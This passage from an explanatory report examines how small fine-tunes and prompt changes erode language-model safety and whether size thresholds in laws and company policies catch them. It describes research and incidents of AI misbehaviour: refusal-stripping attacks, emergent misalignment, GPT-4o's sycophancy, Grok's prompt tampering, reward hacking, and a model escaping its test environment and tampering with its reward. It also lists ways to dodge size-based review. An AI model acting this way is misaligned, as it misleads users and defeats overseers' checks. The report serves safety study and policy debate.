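Developers can also train a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. Forcing the first five tokens of the trained model's answer then produced a harmful answer only 2.8 percent of the time. The model also lost less safety when fine-tuned on harmless data, but it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of safety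 training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did. How easily a fine-tune removes a model's refusals may therefore depend partly on how the developer trained the model to refuse.

### A small set of safety-critical weights

Safety might also be fragile because it depends on only a few weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored each weight in Llama-2 chat models by its importance for refusals and for ordinary tasks. Setting fewer than 3 percent of the weights to zero, chosen because they mattered for refusals but not for much else, made the 7-billion-parameter model comply with nearly all harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50 percent, compared with 58 percent originally.

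If ordinary fine-tuning damaged safety by changing these weights, freezing them should protect the model. Wei and colleagues tried this while fine-tuning on Alpaca. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered without a refusal phrase.

| Alpaca examples | Nothing frozen | 67 percent frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53 | 23 |
| 50 | 91 | 85 |
| 100 | 94 | 89 |

Freezing the safety-critical weights helped with ten examples but made little difference with 50 or 100. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes through the model that bypass the original safeguards. The 3 percent result explains why a deliberate attack on a few weights works so well, but not most of the damage from harmless data, which happened even when those weights were frozen.

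The freezing experiment is also hard to explain with the simplest account of sensitive directions. Frozen weights can't change even if the path of training curves, so if all the sensitive directions had lain within those weights, freezing them would have worked. Either the method missed some sensitive weights, or other weights became sensitive during training.

### Sensitivity that changes during the fine-tune

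Guo and colleagues have some evidence that training changes how sensitive refusals are to changes in the weights. In their measurements, safety training reduced this sensitivity by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in one part of the last layer. For science questions, the equivalent increase was only a factor of 1.2. On this account, safety training leaves the model in a fairly flat region, and the steep directions reappear during the fine-tune.

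One theory is that the model still recognises harmful requests after the fine-tune but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. If so, refusals should be easy to restore, and they were. After a fine-tune on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero. In one version of the model, starting each answer with an apology cut the rate from 59.6 to 2.1 percent.

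Another of their tests is less convincing. They took the safe model's last-layer internal state at the point where the answer begins and inserted it into the damaged model, which restored 96.9 percent of the original preference for refusing. But the last layer's state almost directly determines the next word, so the swap would probably have worked no matter where in the model the damage arose.

Guo and colleagues also compared different amounts of data, using the same Llama model throughout. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

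| Method | 100 Alpaca examples | 5,000 Alpaca examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training all the weights | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| LoRA | 2.4 | 44.8 |

Fifty times as much data did no additional damage to refusals when training changed all the weights, but the amount of data mattered a great deal with LoRA. Guo and colleagues think that LoRA prevents the early sharpening in the last layers but not a slower drift that builds up over longer training.

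Training all the weights also damaged the model in other ways. Its score on a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge fell from 68.6 percent to 55.0 percent after training on 100 examples, and to 28.0 percent after 5,000. Guessing would score about 25 percent. These were harsh fine-tunes, and part of the lost safety may come from this general damage.

The choice of examples mattered less in Guo and colleagues' experiments than in those by He and colleagues. Guo and colleagues used the same kind of gradient ranking to find the 100 Alpaca examples that should conflict least with safety. Fine-tuning on them still gave an attack success rate of 52.7 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for random examples. He and colleagues measured 3.8 percent for their lowest-scoring set on an older Llama model. How much the examples matter may therefore depend on the model and on how aggressively it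 is trained.

### Personas that a fine-tune can strengthen

Emergent misalignment needs a different explanation, because the model starts to volunteer harmful ideas instead of merely failing to refuse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, who created the datasets of bad advice on cars, careers and other subjects, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o.

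They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity down into 2.1 million features, which people can often interpret. They compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased the most. They then strengthened or weakened these features to see which ones affected the model's behaviour.

The feature with the strongest effect was the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The change in this feature also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the experiments. Several other influential features related to sarcasm.

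Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. A character who gives bad advice makes the answers in a bad-advice dataset more likely, so strengthening that character is an effective way to reduce the training error. But that character also behaves badly on other subjects. The fine-tune doesn't have to teach the model this other behaviour, which would explain why a small dataset is enough.

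Reinforcement learning results also support this idea. The researchers trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a reward for incorrect answers. The reward is a single score, which contains much less information than a written answer, yet the models still became broadly misaligned. Some described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. Versions of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned when fine-tuned on bad advice, which agrees with Betley and colleagues' base-model result.

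A fine-tune may cause misalignment as much by weakening a model's good character as by strengthening a bad one. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature linked to helpful explanations. In misaligned models, this feature's activity fell more than that of any other, and restoring it brought their misalignment score below 1 percent.

Others doubt that the models take on a coherent toxic character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that models trained on insecure code answer quite differently from base models role-playing toxic characters, and interprets the change as a breakdown in how the models handle characters. Rao and colleagues found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of emergent misalignment in their model. The steering experiments show that the toxic-persona feature can cause misaligned behaviour in GPT-4o,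 but they don't show that the same mechanism is responsible in every model.

### Why the general solution is easier to learn

The persona explanation does not fully explain why a model trained on bad medical advice behaves badly outside medicine too, since the training data only requires bad advice about medicine. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner et al., 2026) found that models can learn the narrow behaviour, but that the general behaviour is easier to learn and more stable.

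Their earlier research update, *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, describes the method. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced a model that gave bad answers to about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones. To limit the bad answers to medicine, the researchers added a penalty for any change in the model's predictions on other subjects. This model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

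The general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one and did so with a smaller change to the weights. Random disturbances to the added weights also damaged it less. When the researchers removed the penalty from the narrow model and continued training, it became generally misaligned.

The general solution changed the weights less than the narrow one but changed the model's predictions about twice as much, on medical questions as well as general ones. The researchers suggest that misalignment may lie along a direction that is unusually effective at changing what the model does. In this case, even an exact measurement of the size of the weight change would be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

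When the penalty was too weak, some models gave no misaligned answers at first but became misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights. These models had learned the general direction, but too weakly for it to appear in the tests.

It is less clear why the general solution fits the data better. In a discussion of the results, someone suggested that a narrow model has to recognise when a question is medical, and that its training error rises sharply whenever it fails to. A commenter objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions. Soligo and colleagues leave open why pretraining gives models such a broad and efficient representation of misalignment.

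Neither this result nor the persona account explains why harmless lists and mathematics questions weaken refusals. Both depend on training answers that a malicious character would be likely to give, and correct answers don't make such a character more likely. In the OpenAI experiments, fine-tuning on good advice caused no misalignment. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmless text written by people produced some misaligned answers after 5 to 10 steps, but the model was also becoming slightly incoherent. The cause may therefore have been more general damage.

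## Behaviour changes after small updates to deployed systems

Researchers chose the training data in nearly all the experiments described so far. Companies also update products that millions of people use, and a few of these updates have gone wrong so visibly that the company publicly explained what it had changed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training. Teams often test many minor adjustments separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate the result before launch.

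OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, aiming to make its default personality feel more intuitive and effective, as the company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The updated model also fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a tester pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied.

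One of the changes added a reward signal for reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Others involved memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company did not report retraining the model without the new signal, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

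The pre-release tests mostly gave good results. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It said the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. However, a New York Times investigation, republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team found the new version too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and set up a chat channel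 to discuss sycophancy. The same version had done well in the user trial partly because people came back to it more often. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that managers approved the release to prioritise such engagement figures. If flattery brings users back, a more sycophantic model will score better in a trial that measures return visits.

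OpenAI monitored early use for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation, which reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. The Decoder reported that the previous version also had problems with sycophancy.

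OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. It later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and changed how it approves launches. It committed to treating deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned an opt-in trial phase before some launches. None of these changes depends on how much training an update involves.

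"Small" here describes the effect OpenAI expected the update to have. OpenAI did not publish the compute or the number of examples used, so the case shows that a routine update can go wrong, but not how much training it took.

### Changes to instructions at xAI and Anthropic

Elon Musk's company xAI runs a version of its chatbot Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. In May and July 2025, Grok's replies changed drastically after edits to its instructions and the surrounding code.

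On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that when a user asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary, it discussed an anti-apartheid song and the murder of white farmers. These replies stopped within a few hours. More than a day later, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 am on 14 May, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

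An xAI employee made the change, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). The company blamed a "rogue employee" but did not name them, as CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* reports. The employee bypassed xAI's existing review process for prompt changes, according to the company's statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised additional checks. It had also blamed its staff in February, when Grok had instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, as The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025) notes.

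One insider with access to the prompt could therefore change what Grok told the public without training anything. An insider might also train the model, and that change would be harder to find because nobody can read a model's weights the way they can read a prompt. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* warns of models that covertly serve one person or organisation. Researchers have trained such loyalties into open-weight models in ways that testers miss when they see only the model's inputs and outputs.

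xAI described the July incident as a faulty update and did not call it unauthorised. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a change to code that feeds the bot brought back a set of outdated instructions, according to the company's explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler' on* (2025). The update was live for 16 hours, and during that time Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then temporarily disabled the bot, removed the old code and restructured the system.

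To find the cause, xAI ran experiments that removed parts of the instructions. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes from its statement, the company blamed a few lines that told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. A bot that follows such instructions will tend to answer an extremist post in an extremist tone.

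xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports. Musk's own comments make this doubtful. In a post that Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, likewise pointed to the unfiltered online text in such models' training, in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The instructions may have set off the behaviour while earlier training determined how bad it could get. If so, the same lines might have done little harm in a different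 model, much as the same fine-tuning data affects some models far more than others.

Any threshold based on training compute or data would miss both changes to Grok, because neither was a fine-tune and each would count as zero. For the same reason, the incidents are not evidence about how the amount of training relates to harm.

In a milder case, Anthropic measured a loss of quality, rather than safety, in its Claude Code programming tool. On 16 April 2026, it added a line to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between the model's actions to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. While investigating users' complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt and ran a wider set of tests to see what each line did. In one test, the word limits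 lowered two models' scores by 3 percent, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

### Training faults that developers traced in 2026

OpenAI's post-mortem *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit: the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. No test score had dropped. Investigators noticed the increase because a safety researcher had seen a few mentions of goblins and asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal tics.

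The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators found that it was concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. Mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with that personality as without it.

The Nerdy personality's system prompt asked for playful language, but goblins also appeared in answers produced without that prompt, so the prompt alone could not explain them. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same training tasks that did not. A reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with the words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked. Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of the creatures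 increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

Later training probably spread the habit further. Developers reuse some of a model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. In March 2026 it retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered the creature words from training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress such mentions in that model.

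The 2.5 percent figure is a share of use, not of training, and OpenAI did not publish how much compute the Nerdy training took. The investigation is unusually informative because OpenAI compared answers to identical tasks and tracked the habit with and without the prompt. The habit spread beyond its training setting, as in emergent misalignment, but in a commercial system. If the reward had favoured subtle deception instead of an odd word, users might have taken much longer to notice.

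In February 2026, before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic caught a more worrying fault during the model's reinforcement learning. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in code and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also earning a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. These are forms of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training, returned to a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training tasks.

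By spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of its task environments (a task with its setting and scoring) for problems such as reward hacking or faulty design. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms.

To see what such faults could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. In the cybersecurity simulations, the same model misbehaved less before this training, which is good evidence that the flawed tasks caused the change. But all 80 environments were flawed, so the experiment did not test how much harm a few of them would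 do among thousands of sound ones.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

A handful of cases is enough to show that a routine change can cause harm and pass a company's existing tests, but not how often this happens. OpenAI withdrew one of the five major GPT-4o updates it counted, or 20 percent, but this figure leaves out every minor change and any unnoticed harm from the other four. Companies, like researchers, have little reason to write about uneventful updates. They also rarely publish the compute or data behind the updates they do discuss, so nobody can use these cases to check whether larger updates fail more often than smaller ones.

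The closest thing to a systematic count covers new model versions rather than small updates. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They found one significant new kind of misalignment, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Changes in the rates of known problems were more common. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 of 20 tracked kinds of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

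Misbehaviour rates also changed between releases. In a typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next, although the largest changes were between models. Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during those periods. Some of the variation may therefore come from small changes that don't appear in any list of releases, and some from changes in what users asked.

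Even a company with full access to its own records may fail to find a cause. Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Its audits before release had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. The company searched its training data for the origin of one model's biased reasoning and found examples in reinforcement learning, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. Post-mortems that identify a cause may therefore over-represent faults that are easy to trace, such as the use of a distinctive word.

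Outsiders can check a developer's explanation of a behaviour change only if the training data is public, so nobody outside OpenAI could check its explanation of the GPT-4o update. Ai2, which develops the open OLMo models, reported in September 2026 that the interpretability company Goodfire had traced a loss of safety to individual examples in Ai2's published data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a similar investigation of OLMo 2, in which a harmful behaviour arose during ordinary training on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers ranked the examples by their likely contribution to the behaviour, removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, and repeated that stage of training to see whether the behaviour changed.

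## Size thresholds in laws and company policies, and the arguments over them

Several laws and company policies count the compute used in training, and some include fine-tuning in the count. Most use it to decide which companies have legal duties, or which models are capable enough to need close attention. Their drafters were not trying to catch updates that weaken a model's refusals, so a rule can miss such an update and still serve its purpose. For the same reason, the thresholds in these rules are a poor guide to which updates to test.

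### The European one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. The Act recognises that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but it does not specify when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission's indicator of such a change is the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute.

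Some companies don't know how much compute trained the original and have no way to estimate it. They use fixed figures instead:

- about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, which is a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the Act presumes that a model has the highest capabilities;
- about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model, which is a third of the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses to identify such models.

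The fixed fallback figures can be much stricter than the one-third fraction. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a third is 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the higher fallback figure. But even the lower figure is about 95,000 times the compute estimated earlier for fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples of insecure code.

The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model. Modifications of large models would have reached a fixed threshold more easily than equivalent modifications of small ones.

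For most models, crossing the threshold doesn't require safety testing. The new provider must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data it added. Safety duties apply only if the original model has systemic risk, in which case the new provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change those risks. However, original providers may not foresee the effects of small fine-tunes either, since emergent misalignment surprised specialists.

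The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that modifications below the threshold comply. This seems to leave the original provider responsible, even for changes it did not make. Fine-tuning on new data can alter a model's biases and risks, so if nobody updates the documentation, it may no longer match how the model behaves.

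The European Commission set the threshold high to spare most companies that fine-tune models. It acknowledges that few modifications may use that much compute today and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. The guidelines are not binding and the Commission assesses each case individually, so a company might still count as a provider if its small modification greatly increased systemic risk. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, finds that it is still unclear in practice when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider.

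The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly on other matters. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibited practices and clarifications of scope. The one-third figure is in the guidelines rather than the Act, so the Commission could change it without new legislation. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has also explained, in published answers to common questions, that a company's duties can depend on how far it modifies a model and how much operational control it has over the result.

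### Updates by the original provider

The one-third rule does not apply to a company that updates its own model. The European Commission treats everything the provider does from the start of the main pretraining run, including changes after release, as part of one model's lifecycle.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explains that an earlier draft of the guidelines would have treated a provider's modification of its own model as a distinct model if the modification used more than 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is still over 8,000 times the compute of the insecure-code fine-tune. The final guidelines dropped this threshold, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) confirms that a provider's later development of its model never creates a new model.

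If the model has systemic risk, its provider must continuously assess and reduce that risk. This duty has no minimum update size, so it covers even a fine-tune on ten examples. The measures need only be proportionate to the risk, so not every fine-tune requires a full set of tests. The guidelines suggest more thorough measures at regular intervals and before key decisions, and a voluntary code of practice has its own conditions for updating an assessment. Providers of less powerful models have no equivalent duty to assess systemic risk.

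Fine-tuning through a provider's interface is a borderline case, because the customer chooses the data while the provider keeps the weights. The Commission considers that control of the weights may be important in deciding who made the modification. If the provider counts as the modifier, even a small fine-tune by the customer becomes part of the original model's lifecycle.

### A European test that does not depend on size

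The AI Act has a separate test for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants and some medical devices. A "substantial modification" makes such a system legally new and requires a new assessment of whether it complies with the Act. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the research centre CERRE in a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, explains the definition. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned for in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose, regardless of the amount of training involved.

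Schnurr's hypothetical cases include changes that involve no training. For example, a company might lower the score job applicants need to reach a shortlist, which could change the system's risks without altering its code or model.

In another case, a hospital's supplier updates a program that estimates the risks of surgery, making it more accurate for elderly patients. A second program uses those estimates to decide when to raise an alarm about a patient, and it may then perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Judged alone, the update would probably not count as substantial because the supplier had planned for it, so a test based on compliance and purpose can also miss harm.

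The test also gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly in the initial assessment, because changes within that description may not need a reassessment. Schnurr would add numerical criteria where feasible to make the test more predictable. Schnurr's example is a threshold for the system's performance, which is based on the result of an update rather than the training that went into it.

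### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer.

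California therefore counts fine-tuning compute toward the total that determines which models the law covers. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 0.3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The total, 10.1 × 10²⁵, is just over the threshold, so the model becomes a frontier model. If the model had already been over the threshold, the extra training would not have changed its status. The insecure-code fine-tune used less than one part in 280 million of the threshold, so it would change a model's status only if the model was already within that margin below the threshold.

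Someone who slightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model probably does not count as a frontier developer under the law. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the required amount of compute to train a frontier model, and this person has used only a tiny fraction of that amount.

Under a different provision, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is substantial. Their transparency reports must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

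That provision does not prevent a company from choosing a size threshold as its definition. The company would have to publish its approach and comply with it, so outsiders could at least criticise the choice. If it later materially changed the framework, it would have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is almost the same on these points. It also counts fine-tuning towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and requires a report for a "substantially modified" version without defining the phrase. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

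According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models derived from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. These models were covered if their compute cost more than $5 million, even if they used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Other frontier models had to exceed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The amendment removed the distillation provision and the cost requirements. A distilled model can inherit much of the original's ability with far less compute, so the old text could have covered models that the new one leaves out.

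Both laws deal with catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A fine-tune that made a chatbot flatter its users or suggest hiring a hitman would be serious but would usually fall outside this definition. The laws could still require a report on the modified model, though mainly for other reasons. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls SB 53 a light-touch measure that relies on transparency from developers of the most powerful models.

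### What companies use as triggers for testing

The first safety frameworks from the leading AI companies tied the timing of tests to growth in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic's framework of September 2023 called for new tests after every fourfold increase, and OpenAI's of December 2023 after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase.

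A small fine-tune would never double a model's compute, so these multiples alone would have exempted nearly all routine updates. Anthropic and Google DeepMind partly addressed this by also calling for tests every three months to account for progress in fine-tuning. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months' worth of accumulated improvements. Testing at set intervals covers a long series of small updates that a limit on each update would miss, but it can leave a harmful update in use for months before the next tests.

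Later frameworks rely more on judgement about capability. OpenAI's April 2025 version covers new frontier models and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covers changes in how the company offers a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if those changes mean an earlier report no longer applies. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version calls for another assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

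These triggers would catch a small update that made a model much better at, say, hacking. They are less suited to catching lost refusals, because a model can stop refusing without becoming more capable. For example, training Llama-3.1-8B on one prompt removed most of its refusals but did not change its score on a broad test of academic knowledge.

Anthropic uses a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic has also proposed a federal law that would require developers to update their published safety documentation when they "substantially" modify a model. Like the state laws, the proposal sets no numeric threshold for a substantial modification.

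Companies can run broader tests than these narrow frameworks require, as OpenAI did when it added tests for sycophancy after the failed GPT-4o update.

### The argument against using size alone

Suppose a company reviews an update only when its size exceeds a fixed limit. The argument against this policy has four premises:

1. The review is meant to find updates that make a model less safe.
2. Updates of the same size can differ greatly in their effect on safety.
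3. Some of the most harmful updates are smaller than any limit that would exempt a useful share of routine updates.
4. The people who make an update can choose its size.

If all four are true, the policy will miss harmful updates, and anyone who wants to avoid review can do so.

Size may be a reasonable guide in reviews with other purposes. A company checking whether a model has gained dangerous abilities has more reason to count compute, since abilities tend to grow with large amounts of training. The experiments on refusals therefore don't justify dismissing a size rule meant to track capability.

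The experiments that changed the examples while holding the amount of training fixed provide evidence that updates of the same size can differ greatly in their effect on safety. The attacks with ten examples or a single prompt show that a size limit low enough to cover every harmful update would exempt almost no updates.

Avoiding a limit is easy when the harm requires little training. Someone who wants a model to favour a political party could look for the smallest dataset that works, or divide a larger update into several parts, each below the limit. If the rule counts examples, they could use reinforcement learning on a single prompt. If it counts compute, they could use LoRA, which takes about a third less compute for the same text, or change the system prompt instead of training the model.

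Adding up successive updates would stop people from splitting a large update to stay under a size limit, and California already does this when it totals a model's compute. It would not help when the whole change is small. Even a well-meaning team with a deadline has a reason to keep an update just under the limit if a review would delay it by a week.

The argument rules out size as the only trigger, but it leaves open whether size should be one of several.

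### The case for keeping a size threshold

The main practical advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. The European Commission notes that compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in one figure, and that companies plan their compute before a large training run. Reviewers may reasonably disagree about whether a dataset is risky, but they have less room to disagree about a compute estimate. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and it does not address compute as a proxy for a model's loss of refusals after fine-tuning.

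In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available measure for an initial filter, because it correlates with capabilities and risks and outsiders can verify it. They would use the filter to select models for closer examination, such as safety tests, but would not let compute alone determine what protective measures a model needs.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, partly because better methods produce more capable models with the same compute. Hooker concludes that compute thresholds in their current form are unlikely to reduce risk.

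Both works are mainly about which whole models governments should watch. Even if Heim and Koessler are right about whole models, the advantages they describe are weaker for small fine-tunes. A large pretraining run needs thousands of chips and months of electricity, which leave records an outsider might check. Yang and colleagues removed a model's refusals in under an hour on one GPU. An outsider would probably not detect a job that small, although the company that ran it could measure its size from its own logs.

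Another defence of size thresholds is that most small updates are harmless, so reviewing them all would waste time that testers could spend on riskier work. This is probably true, although the rate of harm among real updates is unknown. But exempting small updates could still be unsafe, because if they are very common, they could account for most harmful updates even if only a small share of them are harmful.

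The most persuasive defence of size thresholds is that large size can be one of several reasons for review, each sufficient on its own. A large update can change a model's abilities in many areas, and testing it costs little compared with training it. A company could therefore review every update above a certain size and use other triggers for smaller ones. It could still calculate an update's size in advance, but would no longer exempt an update from review just because it is small.

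### An example with 1,000 updates

Suppose a company makes 1,000 updates, 20 of them harmful, and has time to review the largest 100. Suppose also that a review always detects harm.

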